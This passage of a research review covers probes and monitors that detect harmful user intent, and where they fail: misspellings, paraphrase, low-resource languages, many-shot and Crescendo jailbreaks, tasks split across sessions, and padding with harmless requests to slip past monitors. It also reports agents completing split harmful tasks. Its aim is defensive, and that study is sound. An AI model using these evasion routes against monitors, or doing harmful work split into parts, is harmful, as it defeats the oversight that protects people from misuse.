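At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without typing errors and 85.4% with them. Reporting only AUROC, which fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, would have hidden most of this drop. The 85.4% was measured with a new threshold set on the misspelled messages, so the threshold is not the main problem.

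A typing error has a large but local effect on activations. Hitting a neighbouring key rotated the activation at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average in three models, without changing its length. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained. The activation that the probe reads rotated by only 4.7° when the typing error was ten tokens before the end of the message, but by 26.4° when a slash replaced the final question mark. The average angle between the activations for two different prompts was 34.6°.

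These angles do not show that the model's encoding of purpose has moved. A misspelled word is a different token, so its activation ought to change. If v is the probe's direction and the error changes the activation from z to z′, the score changes by

v · (z′ − z)

This is zero whenever the change is perpendicular to v, however large the angle between z and z′.

Comparisons with other probes suggest that the original linear probe was applied in the wrong place. A more powerful classifier at the same token did not help, since a small neural network's true-positive rate fell by 12.5 percentage points, slightly more than the linear probe's. Probes that used more of the message did much better. The table gives the loss for each probe on the original set of errors and on a harsher test that misspelled every second word.

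| What the probe reads | Errors mostly near the end | Every second word misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, all tokens weighted equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Every probe lost accuracy in the harsher test, which leaves few tokens intact. Heavy misspelling also sometimes changed the model's behaviour. Llama refused to help someone break into the Pentagon when the request was spelled normally, but it described the building's security measures in general terms when half the words contained errors. Some of the probes' lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in how the model processed the request.

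David and colleagues also tried two repairs that still read a single token. The first, training the probe on messages with random typing errors, reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. The second adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and discards the text before the model answers. A probe retrained at that position caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without errors and 98.7% with them, although its training data contained no added errors. This would be expected if the information was available all along and the original probe read it at a bad position. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found a similar failure with jailbreaks. Probes that missed a harmful request at the end of the prompt could often detect it at the words of the request itself.

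The tests so far used prompts from datasets in the probe's training data. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, the linear probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, even without typing errors. The added text raised this to 47.2%, but it did not make the probe more robust to typing errors, which lowered detection by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it. Unfamiliar datasets therefore lowered detection far more than misspelling did. The researchers conclude that such probes learn "an intent-aligned mixture rather than intent in isolation", because intent and the style of each dataset are linked in the training data.

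### Paraphrase and dialect

Kwon's probes recognised purposes in openings with unseen phrasing, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes reversed many of their classifications of harmless requests after a paraphrase. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a similar weakness in probes for true and false statements, which got steadily worse as the statements looked less like the training data, even for facts that the model answered correctly.

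*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which concerns honesty, reports an even sharper drop. A direction fitted to questions in their original wording had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on familiar data but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, which changes the wording much more. The amount of rewording therefore does not explain the drop well, and some other difference between the familiar and paraphrased data may have contributed.

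Dialect is a natural form of rewording. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts in Standard American English with versions in African American Vernacular English. A model built to measure similarity of meaning gave pairs of tweets an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yet on paired reasoning problems, a simple classifier identified the user's dialect from the activations of nine chat models with at least 99% accuracy.

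Activations can thus encode dialect very clearly even when two texts mean nearly the same thing. Yang did not test probes for harm or purpose, but the result suggests that such a probe could learn to flag a dialect if that dialect was more common in the harmful training requests than in the harmless ones.

### Other languages

Translation is a harder test because it changes nearly every word but keeps the purpose. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) ablated the refusal direction found in English while models responded to harmful requests in other languages. According to Balani and Panda, this removed refusals almost completely in thirteen languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one Qwen model and found that the direction transferred unevenly. Both papers tested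 refusal rather than purpose.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text online, but only 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction built from the first ten languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in most of the other six with an AUROC above 0.85, even in cases where the model usually answered the harmful ones. Harmful requests scored lower in these languages, so the threshold set on the first ten no longer fitted. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

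This is good evidence of a threshold problem, but Balani and Panda argue that the harmless requests in the comparison were too easy to recognise. They used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. There, the losses they found with Qwen in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic also appeared with a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, which had AUROCs of 0.804, 0.767 and 0.547. They conclude that the representation itself degrades in these languages.

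One possible cause is how models split text into tokens. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and token count accounted for roughly half of the difference between language groups. Hindi is an exception, since in Qwen it needs about as many tokens as Amharic but kept an AUROC of 0.931.

The experiment does not fully support the conclusion about the representation. Balani and Panda trained the probe only on English and chose its layer using English, so the low scores show only that this probe fails in Amharic. A probe trained on Amharic requests might recover the distinction, which would mean that the information is still present but represented differently. Machine translation may also have obscured the distinction. XSTest's pairs often depend on one word, such as "process" or "person", and mistranslating that word could erase the difference while barely affecting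 an overall measure of translation quality.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let e be the average activation for unsafe requests minus the average for safe ones in English, and let f be the same difference in another language. The share that remains is

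(e · f) / (e · e)

For literal translations at layer 16, this share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili on a Llama model, at 27%.

A small positive share is compatible with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues found, because two groups can have close averages and still hardly overlap. A negative share is harder to reconcile with those AUROCs, because it means unsafe requests scored lower on average than safe ones. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5, but they used different requests and layers. Aziz and colleagues also built their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, which may have removed features specific to English.

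Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the translated harmful requests to suit local culture and usage. Within each language, the literal and rewritten versions gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. This suggests that the signal is stable under rewording, but high similarity was likely because both directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for safe requests. Any difference in subject or format between the safe and harmful sets would therefore appear in both directions.

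### Sparse features on similar texts

A feature's label is based on texts that activate it, so a feature can fit its label and still miss similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and calculated the share of new passages that activated the feature. They call this share the feature's sensitivity. It corresponds to what Kunievsky and Evans call consistency.

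On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. Some features with clear meanings did much worse. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People who compared the missed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79% indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83% of the new passages that activated the feature, so poor imitations do not explain most of the misses.

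The averages probably overstate how reliable features are in general. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context to activate, which removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. A feature for purpose might well need a long context, because the evidence of purpose can be several sentences away from the request.

Larger dictionaries may do worse partly because specific features displace general ones. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature activates instead. A feature for harmful purpose could likewise stay inactive on malware attacks if the dictionary also had a feature for them.

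Features can also combine safety with language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied features in eight languages that predict whether a model's reply will be harmful. In Llama and Qwen, these features pointed in similar directions to features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two were largely separate. Changing the safety features sometimes also changed the language of the reply.

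A feature could score high on sensitivity in the test by Tian and colleagues without representing purpose, because the new passages keep the subject of the originals. A feature for malware would respond just as reliably to new passages about malware. A better test would use new passages that keep the purpose but change both the wording and the subject.

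## Purposes spread across several requests

Someone who wants to misuse a model can split a task into several requests that each look harmless alone, then combine the answers. This technique, called decomposition, spreads the evidence of purpose across the requests, whereas rewording a request leaves it all in one message. Activations hold only the evidence of purpose that the text supplies, so there is less evidence to find in the activations for each request.

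### The information limit

Let P be the user's purpose, X everything in the model's context (the system prompt, earlier messages and the current request) and A the activations. Purpose influences what the user writes, and the text determines the activations:

P → X → A

The mutual information I(P; X) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about P. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

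I(P; A) ≤ I(P; X)

The activations carry no more information about the purpose than the text does. For example, the investigator and the criminal sent the same request about a program's servers, so the activations contain nothing that distinguishes the two. At best, the model can encode the probability that someone who sends this text has a particular purpose.

The inequality limits how much information the activations can contain, but not how easy that information is to extract. A model can combine scattered hints into a form that a simple probe can detect, which is how a probe can outperform a word counter. A model can also fail to use evidence in its context, and then its activations contain much less information than the text.

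### One malicious user in 10,000

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Each of five requests is three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. If the requests are independent once the purpose is known, each multiplies the odds by 3:

(1 / 9,999) × 3⁵ = 243 / 9,999

After one request, the probability that the user is malicious is 3 / 10,002, or about 0.03%. After all five, the odds have risen 243-fold and the probability is 243 / 10,242, or about 2.4%. It would take nine such requests to make malice more likely than not.

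What a monitor can conclude therefore depends on which requests it can connect.

| How the five requests arrive | Highest probability the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| In one conversation | 2.4% |
| In separate sessions that the provider links to one account | 2.4% |
| In separate sessions that nobody links | 0.03% for each |
| From five unconnected accounts | 0.03% for each |

In the second row, the model's activations still reflect only one request at a time. The provider has to combine the evidence outside the model or put a record of earlier sessions into the context.

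Adding up a score for each request is enough only if the requests are independent. Suppose that 1% of honest users and 1% of malicious users send request A, and the same is true of request B. Honest users send the two independently, so one in 10,000 sends both. Malicious users who send one always send the other, so one in 100 sends both. Neither request alone helps distinguish the two groups, but a malicious user is 100 times as likely as an honest one to send both. A monitor that kept only a score for each request would lose this evidence, because both scores would be neutral.

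Several requests can also be weaker evidence of a user's purpose when they depend on one another. An honest person working on a project asks several related questions, so the fifth may add little to the first four.

### Activations during gradual and split attacks

No one appears to have published a test of a probe trained on single requests and applied to the separate parts of a split task. There is little evidence about activations, and most of it is indirect.

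Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They had a language model rewrite exam-style questions about hazardous subjects into more dangerous ones on the same topics, and kept those that safety-trained models refused. They then compared Llama-3-8B's activations for these questions, for jailbreaks and for versions split into several requests. The jailbreaks lay near the refused questions, while the split requests lay mostly near the original questions, which models answer. Splitting a question into more parts made the requests look more benign.

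The refused and answered questions had similar topics, so subject matter alone probably does not explain the pattern. However, the comparison uses a two-dimensional map of the activations, which can distort distances. A probe trained on the full activations might still separate the groups.

Two other studies concern harmful content that follows a longer context. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) trained small neural-network probes on single-turn examples and applied them to replies to Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless topics and gradually escalates. As the number of turns increased, the probes classified fewer words in the harmful replies as harmful, usually with a sharp drop at the second turn. By the end of the conversation, the replies were closer to the benign training examples than to the harmful ones.

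*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) placed increasing numbers of adversarial examples before the same harmful request. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the activation at the final token moved steadily from the harmful side of the boundary to the benign side as the number of examples grew.

Adding context cannot reduce the information in a text about its sender's purpose, and someone who read the adversarial examples would probably become more suspicious. The drift therefore shows that these models don't encode the accumulated evidence along the direction that separates harmful single requests from benign ones. They might still encode it along another direction.

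### Activation velocity

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, looked for such a direction by training probes on how activations change during a conversation. Their main application is privacy. An AI agent has access to someone's personal records, and an attacker tries to extract information that the attacker should not have. In one scenario, the AI may tell an insurance agent about a patient's policy and current conditions but not the rest of their medical history.

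Let aₜ be the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to turn t. The activation velocity is the change since the previous turn:

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The researchers train a linear probe with weights w to distinguish the changes in attacks from those in benign conversations. They then add up the scores to get the cumulative drift:

Cₜ = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · vₜ

The filter stops the conversation when Cₜ exceeds a threshold. Although this looks like a record of the whole path, the intermediate activations cancel:

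Cₜ = w · (aₜ − a₀)

The cumulative drift depends only on the starting point and the current position. If the score rises by 5 and then falls by 5, the drift is zero. When all conversations start from the same activation, the filter ranks them exactly as an ordinary linear probe with weights w would rank their latest activations. The method differs from such a probe in how it learns w. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the sum does not retain the full path.

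The insurance test used 80 conversations of 20 turns each, half for training and half for testing. On GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the filter caught every attack within three turns. It flagged few benign conversations. The highest rate was 10%, at the second turn on GPT-OSS.

The researchers also tested the protected agents against other kinds of automated attacker. With the threshold chosen on the original attacks, catching all of the new ones took up to seven turns. Setting the threshold to zero caught every attack of two unfamiliar kinds, Crescendo and GOAT, within five turns, but it also flagged one benign conversation for longer on GPT-OSS.

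Catching every attack by the third of 20 turns is useful for a filter, but it suggests that the test required little evidence to accumulate across turns. The way the attackers opened the conversation may have revealed their intent. The baselines did not include a simple text classifier trained on the same conversations, which would have shown how much of the result came from wording.

The benefit of training on changes is also unclear. Das and Fioretto compared their velocity probe with one trained on displacement from the start of the conversation. The displacement probe made no errors on the familiar attacks but missed two Crescendo attacks. The velocity probe caught all the Crescendo attacks but wrongly flagged one benign conversation in the familiar test. They call the comparison preliminary.

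### NeuroFilter on split tasks

A second test used decomposition directly, with 450 harmful and 450 benign sequences of requests. The researchers used 60% of the sequences for training and the rest for testing. The harmful tasks included hate speech, criminal advice and unqualified medical advice. On all six models, accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. For the three models with a reported average across turns, that average was 87% to 89%.

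This is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal a purpose spread over several requests. But all the parts were in one conversation, so the model computed each activation from the text up to that point. If an attacker opens a new session for each part, the model has no earlier parts to draw on. The researchers also do not report matching the benign and harmful sequences by topic, so the probe may have relied partly on subject matter.

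Their single-request experiments make this concern more serious. They trained separate probes to detect which personal attribute, such as a diagnosis, a request was about, then combined the probes for the forbidden attributes. Together, these probes identified privacy violations in the insurance scenario with up to 98% accuracy. A detector can therefore do very well in this scenario by recognising what information the user wants, without representing why they want it.

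A general harmfulness probe trained on jailbreaks never exceeded 65% accuracy on the same requests. The privacy directions for the insurance and interview-scheduling scenarios were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of zero. Das and Fioretto conclude that harmfulness depends on context, but the results would look much the same if each probe had learned the forbidden subject in its own scenario.

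Under their definition of privacy, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient as well as the information. It may be appropriate to share a diagnosis with a treating physician but not with an insurer. This suggests a better test, in which researchers pair each of several recipients with each of several kinds of information, as Sadhu and colleagues did with rules and scenarios. A probe could not then succeed by detecting the information alone.

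### How early text monitors detect a split task

Monitors that read text are a useful comparison because they can examine a whole conversation without depending on what the model encodes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested when such monitors raise an alarm, but did not test activation monitors.

Their decomposition data contain 582 harmful tasks and 583 benign ones, with a median of seven requests per harmful task. A language model played the agent and simulated the tools it used. For each harmful task, the researchers marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. The median window lasted ten messages. The table shows results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and false alarms limited to at most 10% of benign conversations.

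| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Current action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation | Overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation | Current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | Evidence in the quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

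Reading the whole conversation helped, but the monitor that received only the current message also did well. This is consistent with the information limit because the agent writes each message with the earlier requests in its context, so a single message can reveal the accumulated task. The harmful action may also be explicit by the time the agent carries out the goal.

Most badly timed flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, while one followed text with no harmful content. Some flags were only slightly early, because the monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Correcting for this brought its results close to those of the monitor that judged actions.

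A provider might welcome an early warning about a malicious user, but blocking the conversation at that stage would mean acting on weaker evidence, because an honest user could have sent much of the same text. The 50% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. On Gemma, choosing it on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

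The monitors that judged actions also raised false alarms when the agent refused. When the researchers replaced the agent's first harmful commitment with a refusal, these monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models, partly because the request sounded harmful.

### Reasoning about the conversation before replying

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or appeals to authority, and scores both a benign and a malicious interpretation of what the user wants. It then answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

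In multi-turn attacks, TRACE identified at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh. By the seventh turn, it was declining 76% of the time. In benign conversations, it found almost no signs of manipulation at any turn. One would expect this pattern if evidence accumulates as the user sends more text.

The contrast may partly reflect subject matter, since most of the benign conversations the researchers collected were on non-sensitive topics. Separate tests partly address this concern, as TRACE fully answered about 93% of individual requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless, nearly the same share as the original model.

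Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The rate was 19% to 20% on the two kinds absent from training. Many of the signs TRACE detects concern how someone tries to influence the model, not what they want to achieve. An attacker who asks plain questions without pressure or a cover story would show fewer of these signs.

### Split tasks in separate sessions

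The problem is harder when no single conversation contains all the parts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that use databases, file storage and other workplace services. A language model split each task into three to nine parts. The researchers gave the agents one part at a time and cleared the conversation history between parts. The agents could still find changes they had made to files and databases in earlier steps.

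Three guard models (safety classifiers such as Llama Guard) labelled about 97% of the parts benign when given each part alone. In a sample of 150 parts, human judgements agreed with the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so the models were probably not overlooking obvious signs of harm. Most parts contained little evidence of the larger task.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, but refused at least one part of only 6% to 17% when the tasks were split. They completed at most 3% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent could not complete a step, not because it refused.

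Brown and colleagues tested whether a provider could better detect attacks split across several requests by combining requests from the same account. A guard model that read each request separately had an AUROC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of these attacks raised this to 0.76, still well below the 0.89 it reached on jailbreaks after similar training.

They then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. The AUROC was 0.79 with the trained guard model. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for the stored set. Linking the requests therefore helped considerably when the judge could reason about how they were related.

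An attacker can respond by sending many harmless requests among the harmful ones. This defeats a monitor that keeps only the most recent requests, because the harmless ones push out the harmful ones. The monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests is more robust, but dilution still increased its false alarms. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since five suspicious requests among 400 are less unusual for an honest user than five out of five.

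Another weakness is that the monitor chooses which requests to keep by ranking how suspicious each one looks alone. It could therefore discard requests A and B from the earlier example before they are evaluated together.

Separate sessions also give a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. In the benchmark from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), about 1,000 of 1,100 sessions contain no part of an attack. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per session would flag about 50 of those 1,000.

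### Finding related requests

A long history does not fit into a guard model's context, so a monitor has to select the relevant parts. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small text encoder to find requests that serve the same task even if their subjects differ. Their harmless example is someone working on a robotics project who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search for similar texts might not connect these questions.

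For each new request, the system retrieves the most closely related earlier ones and gives them all to a guard model. The researchers tested it on requests that a language model had paraphrased. Four guard models recognised 39% to 54% of the requests that belonged to harmful tasks when the system retrieved one earlier request, and 59% to 77% when it retrieved five.

Better retrieval would not completely solve the problem. When the researchers gave the guard models five requests known to belong to the same task, the models still recognised only 62% to 78% of the harmful cases. The remaining failures must come from the guard models or from a lack of evidence in the requests.

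Retrieval was also less reliable for harmful tasks. The researchers hid parts of known tasks among 50,000 real user requests. Their encoder's top result came from the correct task 96% of the time, but this fell to 77% after they added similar-looking requests from other tasks. In that harder test, the five encoders they compared found the correct task for 88% to 96% of benign requests but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

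In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider cannot identify users. Their system uses two text encoders. One learns to place parts of the same malicious task close together, and the other helps keep the system from grouping honest users merely because they discuss the same subject. On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, the system detected more than 76% of malicious tasks with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. None of the test tasks appeared in the training data.

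This is a strong result for a system without user identities, but the data may make the task easier. The malicious tasks come from AdvBench, HarmBench and similar lists, and the benign split tasks come from Alpaca and other instruction collections. The researchers used the same language models to split both, which reduces differences in style, but the subjects still differ. The system could therefore have learned which subjects are common in lists of harmful requests, as can happen with probes trained on these collections.

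When a provider groups requests from unidentified users, five requests that would be suspicious from one person may come from five honest people with unrelated projects. The 243-fold increase in the odds applies only if the same person, or people working together, sent all five. Liao and colleagues warn that their method could block honest users by combining unrelated requests into an apparently harmful task. The method also requires the provider to store and search sensitive conversations.

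*Magnet* (2026) avoids inferring intent and tracks what a user has become able to do. For each session, it records which of a list of capabilities the user has demonstrated, as a vector v of ones and zeros. The user's overall record after n sessions is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

where ∨ means that an entry is one if it is one in any session. Harmless requests cannot remove a capability from the record, so dilution does not erase it. But an honest security tester and an attacker can acquire the same capabilities, and their records would then be identical.

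## Probes as monitors in deployed systems

The monitors that read whole conversations to detect split tasks were language models, which are expensive to run on every request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of a service. A probe needs far less computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

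Developers can run a probe on all traffic and a slower model only on the cases the probe flags. Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, which only the model's developer or anyone who hosts an open model has.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that a probe catches 80% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. If p is the share of requests that are malicious, the share of flags that are correct is

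p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The probe flags 80 malicious requests and 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 9,999. Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are correct, or 0.8%. A provider that blocked every flagged request would turn away 125 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stopped.

Even if the probe caught all 100 malicious requests at the same false-positive rate, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008% while the detection rate stayed the same.

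The same probe looks much better as a first filter. Kale and Vishwanath note that a detector based on a language model takes about a second per item. At that speed, checking the 10,079 requests the probe flags takes less than three hours, compared with more than eleven days for all one million. If the slower check confirms 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly confirms 1% of the legitimate ones, 72 malicious and 100 legitimate requests remain flagged, so 42% of the final flags are correct.

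This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated errors. If both respond to the topic of malware, the slower check will wrongly confirm far more than 1% of the legitimate requests that the probe sends it. The slower check also cannot catch the 20 malicious requests that the probe missed.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber attacks

The Gemini study trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Security experts labelled the short prompts. A prompt counts as harmful if it asks how to carry out a particular attack, and harmless if it asks how a past breach happened or requests a review of code for vulnerabilities. The probes therefore target the requested action, judged from the prompt alone. A student on a security course could send a prompt that the experts would label an attack.

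The researchers were mainly concerned that prompts in use would differ from those in training, particularly in length. A user can paste a whole codebase into Gemini, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for probe designs that work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

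Long prompts make it hard to combine a probe's scores for individual tokens into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens, each scoring +10, is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.9998, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score detects the request, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If one ordinary token in a million gets a high score by chance, a harmless prompt of this length has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

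The researchers' preferred design is a compromise that calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest, so a single stray token usually has less influence. The table compares this design with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
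|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Highest ten-token average (preferred) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

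The preferred design largely solved the problem of length, but not the others. It missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

The study then combined the probe with a language model using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper threshold count as attacks, and only those in between go to the language model. With Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error. The language model might also have classified some of the prompts with extreme scores differently from the probe.

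These findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, however, and could differ in deployment.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons information

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's probe runs continuously while Claude writes its reply. Each training label applies to a whole exchange and marks whether it contains harmful content that the model should refuse to provide.

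Labels for whole exchanges create a problem for a probe that has to give a verdict at every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless question about chemistry and only later diverge, with one becoming harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as half harmful. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the averaged score z̄ at position t the weight

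wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

in the training loss, where the sum runs over all positions k. For example, if an exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the probe pays almost no penalty for having scored the opening as harmless. When it is harmless, the high score at the end is heavily penalised.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because the two ranked the attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did.

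In the final system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted sum of their scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The researchers ran this system alongside the live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

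The probe's score still counts toward the final decision, so if it is too high for chemistry in general, the second-stage classifier has to outweigh that bias.

### Anthropic's probe for prompt injections

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another probe, used in a setting that lets the company's programming agent, Claude Code, run commands without asking the user to approve each one. Before the agent reads a file, web page or command result, the probe checks it for text meant to take over the agent's behaviour. If the probe flags the text, the system still passes the content to the agent, but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

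Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. The probe therefore checks a great deal of ordinary work. Anthropic's account gives no error rates for the probe, only for a separate language model in the system that decides whether the agent may carry out an action.

The person using the agent is not under suspicion here, because an injection comes from a third party, as in the matched-pair experiments.

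### What the deployed systems detect

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their probe with OpenAI's first-stage filter, a fast classifier that identifies biology-related content and sends it for closer examination. The table compares what each system targets.

| System | What it examines | What it is trained or designed to detect | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first-stage filter | Content of the conversation | Topic: biology | A slower classifier |
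| Gemini probes | The user's prompt | Requested action: help with a cyber attack | A language-model check, or a direct verdict at high scores |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The prompt and the reply so far | Harmful content about weapons | A slower classifier |
| Claude Code's injection probe | Files, web pages and command results | Text that tries to redirect the agent | A warning to the agent |

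None of these systems has labels for what a user plans to do with an answer. This is a bigger drawback in computer security, where defenders regularly need the same explanations and even the same code as attackers, than for the most dangerous weapons information, which a provider may want to withhold from nearly everyone.

A first-stage filter like OpenAI's can be useful without detecting the user's purpose, as long as it sends nearly every dangerous conversation to the next stage and screens out most of the others.

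### Asking the model to classify the request

Having the model assess the request just before the probe takes its reading might make the probe more sensitive to purpose. David and Fomin report that in Tillman and Mossing's (2025) work with GPT-4o, adding a description of the monitoring task improved a probe's performance on unfamiliar data. All the instructions tested were relevant to the task, so the experiment could not show whether their meaning caused the improvement.

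In David and Fomin's experiment, the gain of up to about 4 AUROC points was nearly as large with the meaningless labels A and B as with malicious and benign. In a formal test on Llama and Gemma, the two instructions were equivalent to within 2 points. An instruction to classify the message by length, an irrelevant property, added 3.1 points on Gemma, compared with 3.2 for malice, but lowered AUROC by 1.6 points on Llama.

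The result also held for more complex probes that combine many tokens, including designs from the Gemini study. For these probes, the meaningless labels on average came within 0.3 points of the meaningful ones.

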